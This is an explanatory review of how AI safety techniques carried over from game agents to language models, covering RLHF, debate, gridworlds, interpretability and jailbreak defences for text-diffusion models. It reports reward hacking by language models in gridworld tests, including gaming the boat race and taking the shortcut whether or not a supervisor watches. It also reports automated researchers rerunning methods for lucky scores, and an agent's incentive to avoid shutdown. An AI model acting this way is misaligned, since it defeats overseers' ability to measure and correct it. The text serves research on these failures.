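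For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved: (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline). A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks per failure with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

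The agents improved on all ten failures and closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the check for damage detected only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so some of the fixes may have done more damage than the check showed.

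Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the damage check and scored above zero.

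Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could repeatedly test and improve their ideas, whereas the human researchers could not see how theirs performed. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The choice of figure also matters a lot for deception. On average, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 per cent, but Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than these human researchers.

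Even with these reservations, the study is strong evidence that automated researchers can overtake one kind of preparation. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each, at about $4 an hour, cost about $130, not counting the graphics processors. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a full eight-hour attempt would cost $1,200. Someone who spends 2026 working out a training recipe for a failure that already has good benchmarks is producing something a laboratory could soon get in a day.

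Human guidance did not help either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty where the agents chose their own direction. This is only weak evidence against the multiplicative picture, because human understanding was supposed to multiply the judging of results, and the benchmarks had already settled what counted as a good result.

Human researchers had also done much of the preparation, including writing the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following work from 2023. Removing the literature survey in a sycophancy test cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. If that result holds up, organised knowledge of earlier work made the agents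 about 40 per cent more effective, close to the invented multiplier of 1.5. But the test was a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it cannot show whether the advantage would stay in proportion as agents improve.

The findings do not extend to research whose results are hard to check, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test whether the fixes would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which is easy to recognise when there is a score. But a reviewer would have to understand the subject to notice a flaw in a theory of how models come to deceive.

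### When it was aimed at the wrong risk or the wrong developer

Preparation can also work as intended but address a problem that turns out not to be the important one. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment and leave out what they call structural risks, in which many people, organisations and AI systems together cause harm that none of them could have prevented alone. For example, people could gradually lose influence as they leave more decisions to AI. Better alignment of each system would not be enough to prevent this, because every system might already be doing what its developer and user intended.

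Their defences against misuse also assume that dangerous abilities will appear in the most advanced models of a few central developers, who can then restrict access to them. If the danger instead came from combining several easily copied components, a safeguard on one would achieve little, since an attacker could rebuild that component without the safeguard.

A developer also has to be willing to use the technique. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is usually mostly performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be safe but which hardly anyone would follow. A more serious proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In theory, it avoids most of the weaknesses they examined. But they expect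 it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private laboratories afraid of falling behind are unlikely to choose it, though publicly funded projects might.

Suppose a technique would halve the risk from any laboratory that used it, but it suits only one, which has a one-in-four chance of building the first dangerous system. If there is an even chance that this laboratory will accept the cost, there is a one-in-eight chance that the technique will be used on that system. Improving the technique further would do less good than making it cheaper or adapting it for the other laboratories.

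Companies will probably develop a technique themselves if it has no safety tax and improves the product, but they will leave it unused if the tax is too high. Early work is therefore most likely to matter for techniques that companies would not have developed themselves but will use once they exist. Dung and Mai also see value in keeping some unused methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems begin to resist being shut down, it would help to have a different way of training them ready, even if no laboratory wants it today.

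## How safety ideas from game-playing agents fared with language models

Between 2014 and 2020, AI safety researchers mostly experimented on game-playing agents and simulated robots. Language models have since replaced those systems, so we can check how the change affected the earlier work. The problem a paper poses, its method, its code and data, and its authors' skills can all go out of date at different speeds.

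### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many tasks don't come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot might satisfy a simple definition without making anything a person would want to eat.

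Their solution was an early form of RLHF. While an agent practises in a simulator, a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network that predicts these choices, called the reward model, keeps learning from them as the agent trains. If R(A) is the total reward it predicts for clip A, then its probability that a person prefers A to B is

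e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If two options have equal predicted rewards, a person is assumed to have a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the person prefers it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time.

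Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game had mixed results. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

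When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going forever. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. The next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations by human experts. Its agents became better than people at two of nine games without seeing the score, but also found ways to exploit the learned reward.

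Researchers then tried the method on text, first to continue passages in a particular style (2019) and then to write summaries (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to nearly everything customers asked of GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and trained a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
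2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons.
3. The model practised on 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the largest version to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. When the answer should have come only from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent. InstructGPT's final training runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. However, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, and InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when users told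 it to be as biased as possible.

The rule for turning comparisons into a reward, and the training loop around it, carried over from robots to text, but almost everything else was different. The agents of 2017 started with random behaviour, whereas InstructGPT started with a model that had already learned to write, and comparisons of Atari clips were of no use for training it. Ouyang and colleagues could have kept collecting comparisons as the model changed, as the Pong experiment had shown was important, but in practice most of their comparisons came from the model after supervised training, before reinforcement learning. Christiano and Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and Leike led the team behind InstructGPT.

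InstructGPT is one of the best examples of early preparation proving useful, because its training method had been developed five years earlier on simulated robots. Yet Ouyang and colleagues presented their work on it as an alternative to early preparation. They called earlier alignment research rather abstract and preferred to improve current systems, where researchers can quickly see what works. They admitted that this would not expose problems that only appear in superhuman systems.

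RLHF makes up a smaller share of training now that reasoning models also practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that RLHF remains important in "fuzzier" areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments. Even there, AI systems often replace human raters. So the 2017 problem of how to train a system for a goal nobody can write down is still open where a program can't check the answer.

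### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking, have already come up in the examples of the robot that knocks over a vase and the robot that stops looking for messes. The paper also uses an office cleaning robot to illustrate the other three. In scalable oversight, the robot has to separate rubbish from lost property when it can't ask people about every object. In safe exploration, it should try different ways to mop without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift happens when a robot that learned to clean offices goes to work on a factory floor.

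Reward hacking is the problem that has changed least. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on safety tests published with the model in May 2025, has a chapter on reward hacking. The problem was also one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers to fix. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), it is subtler in reasoning models than in earlier systems and has more severe consequences, because these models can act on their own in coding environments.

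The problem of side effects persists in language models under a different name. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, includes a test of whether the model avoids destroying a user's data. A coding agent that deletes someone's files while tidying a folder causes roughly the same kind of side effect as a robot that breaks a vase while cleaning.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed. In 2016 the problem was that a person could judge the robot's work but couldn't do so often enough. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define it as the problem of supervising systems more intelligent than humans, and cite the 2016 paper for it. A method that saves human time would solve the old problem but might do nothing for the new one, because having fewer answers to judge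 doesn't help a person who can't judge any of them.

Neither system card has a heading for safe exploration or distributional shift. Language models learn a lot about the world before they act in it, so they don't need to learn by trial and error that a wet mop shouldn't go in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is perhaps too general to be a useful heading now, because users constantly give language models inputs unlike their training data. Jailbreaks are partly a distributional shift problem.

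The proposed solutions have held up much worse than the problems they were meant to solve. For side effects alone, Amodei and colleagues suggested five kinds of approach: a hand-written penalty for changing the environment, a learned penalty, a penalty for having influence, methods that take other agents' interests into account, and making the robot uncertain about its reward. They also found faults in some of these. One way to measure influence is empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions can carry into the future state of the world. A button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can press it or not. A penalty on empowerment might also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it. None of the five is a standard stage in the training recipe that Karpathy described in 2025.

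"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also left out hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are among the most common failures of 2026. This is probably because its main example was a cleaning robot, which doesn't answer questions or read documents written by strangers. The paper proposed experiments but had no dataset or software that could go out of date. The people who wrote it had a lot of influence on what came next. Christiano and Schulman worked on InstructGPT, and Amodei and Olah were among the founders of Anthropic.

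### Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* turned eight safety problems into games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each game has a reward that the agent can see and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers wanted. In a typical game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses a point for every step.

In the off-switch game, the shortest path goes through a cell where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for the rest of the game. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward, but the designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so their hidden score ignores the games in which it is stopped. Leike and his DeepMind colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to get the visible reward quite well but did badly on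 the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward.

A2C and Rainbow are no longer leading systems, but the games work with language models, partly because, by luck, the software could already draw each grid as text characters. Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models those characters and a list of possible moves, without explaining the rules or the safety problem. They hoped this would keep the models from recognising games that might appear in their training data. Each model played each game 100 times.

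In the absent-supervisor game, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is watching. All four models took it whether or not one was watching. GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score, out of a maximum of about 40. The boat-race game rewards an agent for crossing certain cells, though the agent is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells and continued after noting in its reasoning that it had been doing this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4, close to the maximum.

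A good score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score in the off-switch game, but Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. It walked into the cell, and when the game stopped, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. The designers in 2017 could be fairly sure what their simple agents were responding to, but researchers testing a language model also have to check how it interprets the symbols.

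Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the games. The visible reward went up, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough from the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. They explored too little, whereas the 2016 worry about safe exploration was mainly that an agent would try too many dangerous things.

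*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reused five of the grid games and added five realistic counterparts, including a database migration and the handling of support tickets. This seems sensible, because the distinction between visible reward and hidden performance applies to databases as well as grids, whereas a model's skill at avoiding lava is rather weak evidence of how it will treat a customer's records. In one respect the grids are even more useful than when they were new. Laboratories find most reward hacking in large proprietary models that outsiders can't retrain, and the grids let outsiders reproduce the behaviour in small models.

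Leike, Martic and Legg co-wrote both the gridworlds paper and the 2017 paper on human preferences. The gridworlds were one part of their research programme, which moved to language models along with at least some of its members.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge unaided. Two debaters each answer the question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

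"AI Safety via Debate" supported its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone and can check proposed answers to harder ones. Each additional round of debate lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

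Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below about a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob points out which. She then has to split that half the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the beginning.

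In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in ordinary language, but said that the dialogue systems of the time were far from human performance, so they used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, chosen by the two debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

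The shift to language models made debate, a method prepared earlier, more useful by providing the debaters. The theory also had to change, because the original version assumed that the honest debater could simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is far beyond any real computer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of simulation, even if the dishonest side can use much more. These versions also cover systems that behave randomly, as language models usually do.

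Experiments on debate have been less encouraging than the theory. In early tests, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. Debates did help in later tests, but mostly when the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not. When the judge has the same information, debate has to help in some harder way than passing on evidence.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles in which the judge could see everything. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with letting the proposer argue for its answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. It made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting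 wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument gave no measurable benefit, because a single independent critique gave most of it. This counts against the 2018 theory, in which debate's power comes from its many rounds. However, they tested only how well debate labels answers, and long debates might matter more when debate is used to train models.

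In October, Carro and colleagues tested human judges on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges started out believing something false about the topic. The share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The gain is encouraging, but with two statements to choose from, the judges still did only a little better than guessing. Their improvement on related questions that the debate hadn't covered was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 went from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance.

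Debate is still experimental as a training method. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another 2026 study provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

Later tests could reuse little from the digit experiment, and rely instead on reading passages, programming contests and written claims. But the research community grew. Irving continued the work at Google DeepMind and then at the UK AI Security Institute, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

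### The mathematical agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to prepare for advanced AI without guessing how engineers would build it. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its technical agenda. They asked how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, make decisions, assign probabilities to mathematical statements it had not proved, and trust a successor smarter than itself. They also wanted an agent that would let people correct it.

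The best-known result was logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and guarantees that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The theorem still holds, but laboratories don't use it to train language models.

One of the agenda's problems did carry over to language models. An agent that earns reward by finishing a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Soares and his colleagues analysed this problem in 2015, and none of the solutions they examined met all their requirements. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cites their paper in its explanation of the off-switch game, which Qwen3 won by accident in 2026. The problem moved from a mathematical paper to a gridworld and then to a language model, but the mathematics was not carried over.

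In 2018 the institute announced new research directions that it would mostly keep private. In 2020 it said that this newer work had largely failed, a statement that did not cover the original agenda. In January 2024 it put policy and communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it closed its agent-foundations programme, which had continued the original agenda. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence.

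Mathematics that assumes nothing about neural networks doesn't go out of date when they change, so paradigm shifts were not the main trouble here. But such mathematics gives no direct advice about training networks, and the institute decided that too little time was left to close the gap. People choosing what to prepare need work that will lead to something developers can use, as well as work that will still be true in ten years.

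### From image networks to transformers

Chris Olah's interpretability work is a common example of research that had to start again. In *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, Wentworth wrote in 2022 that Olah's team had done very good work on image networks and then had to restart from "roughly square zero" on transformers. He thought some skills had probably transferred, but expected the team to be back at square zero after the next paradigm shift. He advised looking for principles that hold for both kinds of network.

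In their 2020 article *Zoom In*, Olah and his colleagues had proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something meaningful, such as a curve or a wheel. Features connect to form circuits. In one image network, a car detector responded to windows above a car body and wheels below it. They also suggested that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They noticed that the image network spread its car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, and they called this superposition.

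In December 2021 the team, by then at Anthropic, published its first long paper on transformers. It studied tiny models with at most two layers, and left out the part of each layer that resembles the networks the team had studied before. Its main discovery was the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. An induction head needs two parts of the network in different layers, and the image networks had nothing quite like it. "Square zero", Wentworth's phrase from a few weeks later, was therefore a reasonable description of the team's findings, because the curve detectors of 2020 didn't explain how a transformer completes a sentence.

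The main tools for studying image models didn't transfer to language models either. The team had learned what an image neuron responds to by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the neuron was as active as possible. That works because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move the word "car" slightly closer to "cat". The team wrote new software for transformers and relied more on collecting real passages that strongly activated a feature, as it had already done with real images alongside the artificial ones.

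The ideas did better. In 2022 the team returned to superposition in small artificial networks, and showed that a network can store more features than it has neurons if only a few of them are active at a time. This suggested a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to reconstruct the activity x of the first from a long list of features f, most of which should be zero. In its simplest form it learns to minimise

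‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|f_i|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the price of using more features. In 2023 the team used this on a transformer with one layer, and in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Barez and colleagues trace the method back to decades of work on sparse coding, which began well before there were transformers.

In 2024 Liv Gorton also applied sparse autoencoders to the older image network that Olah's team had studied, and found curve detectors the team had missed. This is close to the test Wentworth proposed, which was whether a tool is useful for both images and text.

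Wentworth was right about the tools and the catalogue of findings but too pessimistic about the concepts. Superposition, first noticed as an oddity in a car detector, became a central problem in research on language models. It still took about three years to get from the idea to a method that worked on a transformer, so a team that starts three years before crunch time would have no time to spare. Barez and colleagues list the transfer of these methods beyond transformers as an open problem, and later experiments on recurrent and diffusion models offer some evidence on it.

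### How far to trust the record

These six cases make early preparation look more successful than it was. People still discuss them because something came of them, while ideas that led nowhere are mostly forgotten. The five suggestions for avoiding side effects are a fairer sample, because Amodei and colleagues listed them together before anyone knew which would succeed. None of the five has entered the standard training recipe in the ten years since.

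The cases aren't independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, the work on human preferences and the debate proposal. Leike worked on human preferences, the gridworlds and InstructGPT. If these people were unusually good at choosing problems, or just worked at the laboratories that built the next generation of AI, a typical researcher should expect less of their own work to survive.

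RLHF suited language models, but OpenAI also used it to turn them into products, and trained ChatGPT in largely the same way as InstructGPT. Assistants that follow instructions became the standard form of AI partly because RLHF could produce them, so the method helped create the paradigm it suited. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about how well safety researchers can prepare for a paradigm that other people will build for their own reasons, without their involvement.

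| Work | Problem statement | Method | Code and data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, 2017 | Still open where a program can't check the answer | In use, for a smaller share of training and often with AI raters | Clip comparisons no use for text | Christiano and Leike went on to InstructGPT |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Reward hacking the same; side effects renamed; scalable oversight now a harder problem | None of the five fixes for side effects in the standard recipe | None to carry over | Several helped to build today's language models |
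| Gridworlds, 2017 | Visible reward against hidden performance still in use | The agents tested then are history | Games reused as text in 2026 | Three authors also worked on human preferences |
| Debate, 2018 | More pressing as AI improves | Theory repaired; tests mixed; training experimental | Digit experiment replaced by text and code | Irving continued at Google DeepMind and the UK institute |
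| Mathematical agenda, 2014 | Shutdown problem survives in tests | Theorems still true, but not in use for training | Little to carry over | Programme closed in 2024; Soares turned to public advocacy |
| Circuits, 2020 | Unchanged | Features, circuits and superposition carried over; main tools replaced | Catalogue of image features no use for text | Olah's work continued at Anthropic |

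## Experiments on moving techniques to new kinds of model

The architecture, training methods and capabilities of leading AI systems all changed between 2016 and 2026, so it is hard to tell from the history of older safety ideas which change weakened them. Experiments can better isolate the cause. Researchers take a technique that works on one kind of model, apply it to a model that differs mainly in one respect, and measure how much of the effect remains. Since 2024, small teams have done this with recurrent models and text-diffusion models. Chain-of-thought monitoring is undergoing a similar but unplanned test as developers change how their models reason.

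### Recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV need less compute than a transformer on long texts, because the internal summary they carry forward, called the state, has a fixed size. By 2023 both could roughly match transformers of the same size, and it seemed possible that developers would switch to them. Researchers therefore had reason to test whether tools built on transformers would still work on them.

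Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them. The simplest was steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. Researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows the behaviour, and calculate

v = (average activity with the behaviour) − (average activity without it).

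They then multiply v by a number that sets the direction and strength of the push, and add the result to one layer while the model is answering. Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with a Llama 2 transformer of the same size.

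Steering worked on the recurrent models without any change to the method, though its effects were weaker than in transformers. The largest shift in Mamba was 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in BTLM, and steering had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because everything such a model retains from earlier text has to fit into its state. They therefore calculated a second steering vector from the state. This vector worked, and in one demonstration it made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. But using both vectors together added only slightly to the effect, perhaps because steering the activations already changes the state.

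The tuned lens, their second tool, shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. In a modern transformer, each layer adds an update to a running total,

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

so the total after any layer is a draft of the final prediction. The lens is a small trained translator for each layer that turns the draft into probabilities for the next word. Mamba and RWKV have the same running total, and the lens needs nothing else. On three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, the drafts improved steadily with depth, and the tuned lens beat its untrained predecessor at every layer, just as it does on transformers. The one oddity came from Mamba's use of the same table of numbers to read words in and to write them out. In the earliest layers the lens simply returned the word the model had just read.

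The last test, the one most directly relevant to safety, was whether a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) could recover the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts, then tried them on hard questions from Bob's. The better probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two probing methods that learn without labels did worse, as they had on the transformer.

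The researchers had put these faults into small models, so the result is little evidence about a large model that had learned to deceive by itself. It does show that the method worked almost as well on the new architecture.

### Circuits in Mamba

Circuit analysis is more demanding, because it has to establish which parts of a network perform a task and how they work together. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, chose a task that researchers had already analysed in transformers. The model reads one sentence that introduces three friends and another in which two of them give a necklace to somebody, and it must supply the third friend's name. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters gets this right about 96 per cent of the time.

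The basic method needed little adaptation. It involved running the model on one prompt, replacing a layer's activity with its activity on a prompt with different names, and checking whether the answer changed. Of the model's 48 layers, layers 0 and 39 mattered most. After some modification to keep track of word positions, two automatic search methods from the transformer literature also reduced the network to a sparse set of connections that could do the task.

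Finding out how information moves from one word to another was harder. In a transformer, only attention moves it. A Mamba layer has two routes, the state and a convolution (a small filter that mixes each word with the few before it), so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso needed a test that blocked both. They blocked both routes in every layer, then reopened one layer at a time until the model was right about 90 per cent of the time. Layer 39 was always the first they had to reopen. In 82 per cent of cases they could leave layer 0 blocked, so it apparently works mostly on each word by itself. Researchers suspect that a transformer's first layer joins up the pieces of longer words, but Mamba's first layer may do something else.

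They also found that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward before the state stores it, but they could not explain why. When they overwrote the stored name with another, the model's answer changed to match. They say they only partly understand the circuit. The method carried over, but the findings required new experiments, as they did when Olah's team moved from image networks to transformers.

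Two years later the list of successes was not much longer. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that researchers had adapted steering, the tuned lens, the editing of stored facts and circuit analysis to recurrent models "with varying success". They say it is still unclear how a recurrent state stores information, whether it uses superposition as transformers do, and how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates. Some theoretical work suggests that transformers and state-space models do related computations, which would help explain why the tools transferred as well as they did.

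The expected switch away from transformers has not happened on any large scale. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that transformers still underlay nearly all leading systems. But Barez and colleagues point out that a much smaller change, the mixture of experts, already complicates circuit analysis. If a researcher replaces the activity in one layer, the routers in later layers may pick different experts, which makes it hard to tell whether the replaced activity or the rerouting changed the answer. A tool can therefore lose some of its reliability even when the model is still a transformer.

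### Safety training for text-diffusion models

A chat model that writes from left to right chooses each word based on the words before it. If a reply opens with an apology and a refusal, the most likely continuation is more refusal. Safety training can therefore get a model to refuse harmful requests mainly by making those few opening words very likely. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment, and standard training mostly produces it, according to *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025). The later parts of a reply get little safety training of their own.

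A text-diffusion model predicts every missing word from the words on both sides and keeps only some of its predictions on each pass. It can choose a word in the middle before it chooses the opening, so the opening has less influence over the rest. The model may begin with a refusal and still give a harmful answer.

Ordinary training still greatly reduces harmful answers from these models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tested LLaDA and Dream, two open diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The versions trained only to predict text gave harmful answers to 86 and 66 per cent of plainly harmful requests, while the versions tuned into assistants did so less than 2 per cent of the time. The weakness appears when someone deliberately tries to make the model misbehave.

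*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to put an end-of-reply marker wherever harmful text would have appeared, so what it learns does not depend on the order in which it fills its blanks. The paper compares this method with ordinary refusal training, which teaches the model to produce a complete refusal, and with preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five kinds of attack.

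| Model | No extra training | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2 | 51.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream | 40.2 | 36.4 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

Refusal training stopped 9 to 15 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while A2D stopped 84 to 93 per cent. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by about a point. LLaDA's compliance with long, harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 56 to 47 per cent, though LLaDA-1.5 became more willing to help. The probability the model assigns to the marker rises when harmful text begins to appear, so an operator can also use it as an alarm and stop the reply early.

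Xie and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained LLaDA twice with the same procedure and the same questions, once to refuse in the opening words and once to refuse somewhere between the 20th and 60th word-pieces (the units models process, often shorter than a word). Against eight kinds of attack, the untouched model failed 57 to 80 per cent of the time. Training on the opening cut this to between 22 and 36 per cent, and training on the middle to between 2 and 15 per cent. Since nothing else differed, the gap measures how much protection is lost by keeping the old target, the opening words, on the new kind of model. Attacks redesigned to get around the defence did no better, but the defence was weaker against requests that disguise their purpose.

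Wang and colleagues studied why the failures happen. A left-to-right model chooses the words of its reply in order, but a diffusion model may not, so they measured both when the model settled on a refusal and where in the reply it stood. Refusals took shape in the first 8 per cent of the steps and near the start of the reply. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's harmful replies, a refusal word was at some point the model's top guess near the start of the reply, but the model kept the word in only 4 per cent of them.

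Their remedy needs no training. The procedure that picks the words keeps a refusal word if it stays likely for three steps in a row. This lowered the share of harmful replies in 11 of 12 tests, usually by a modest amount. On a standard set of harmful requests, for example, LLaDA's rate fell from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent and Dream's from 10 to 5.3. In the twelfth test, LLaDA's rate rose from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent.

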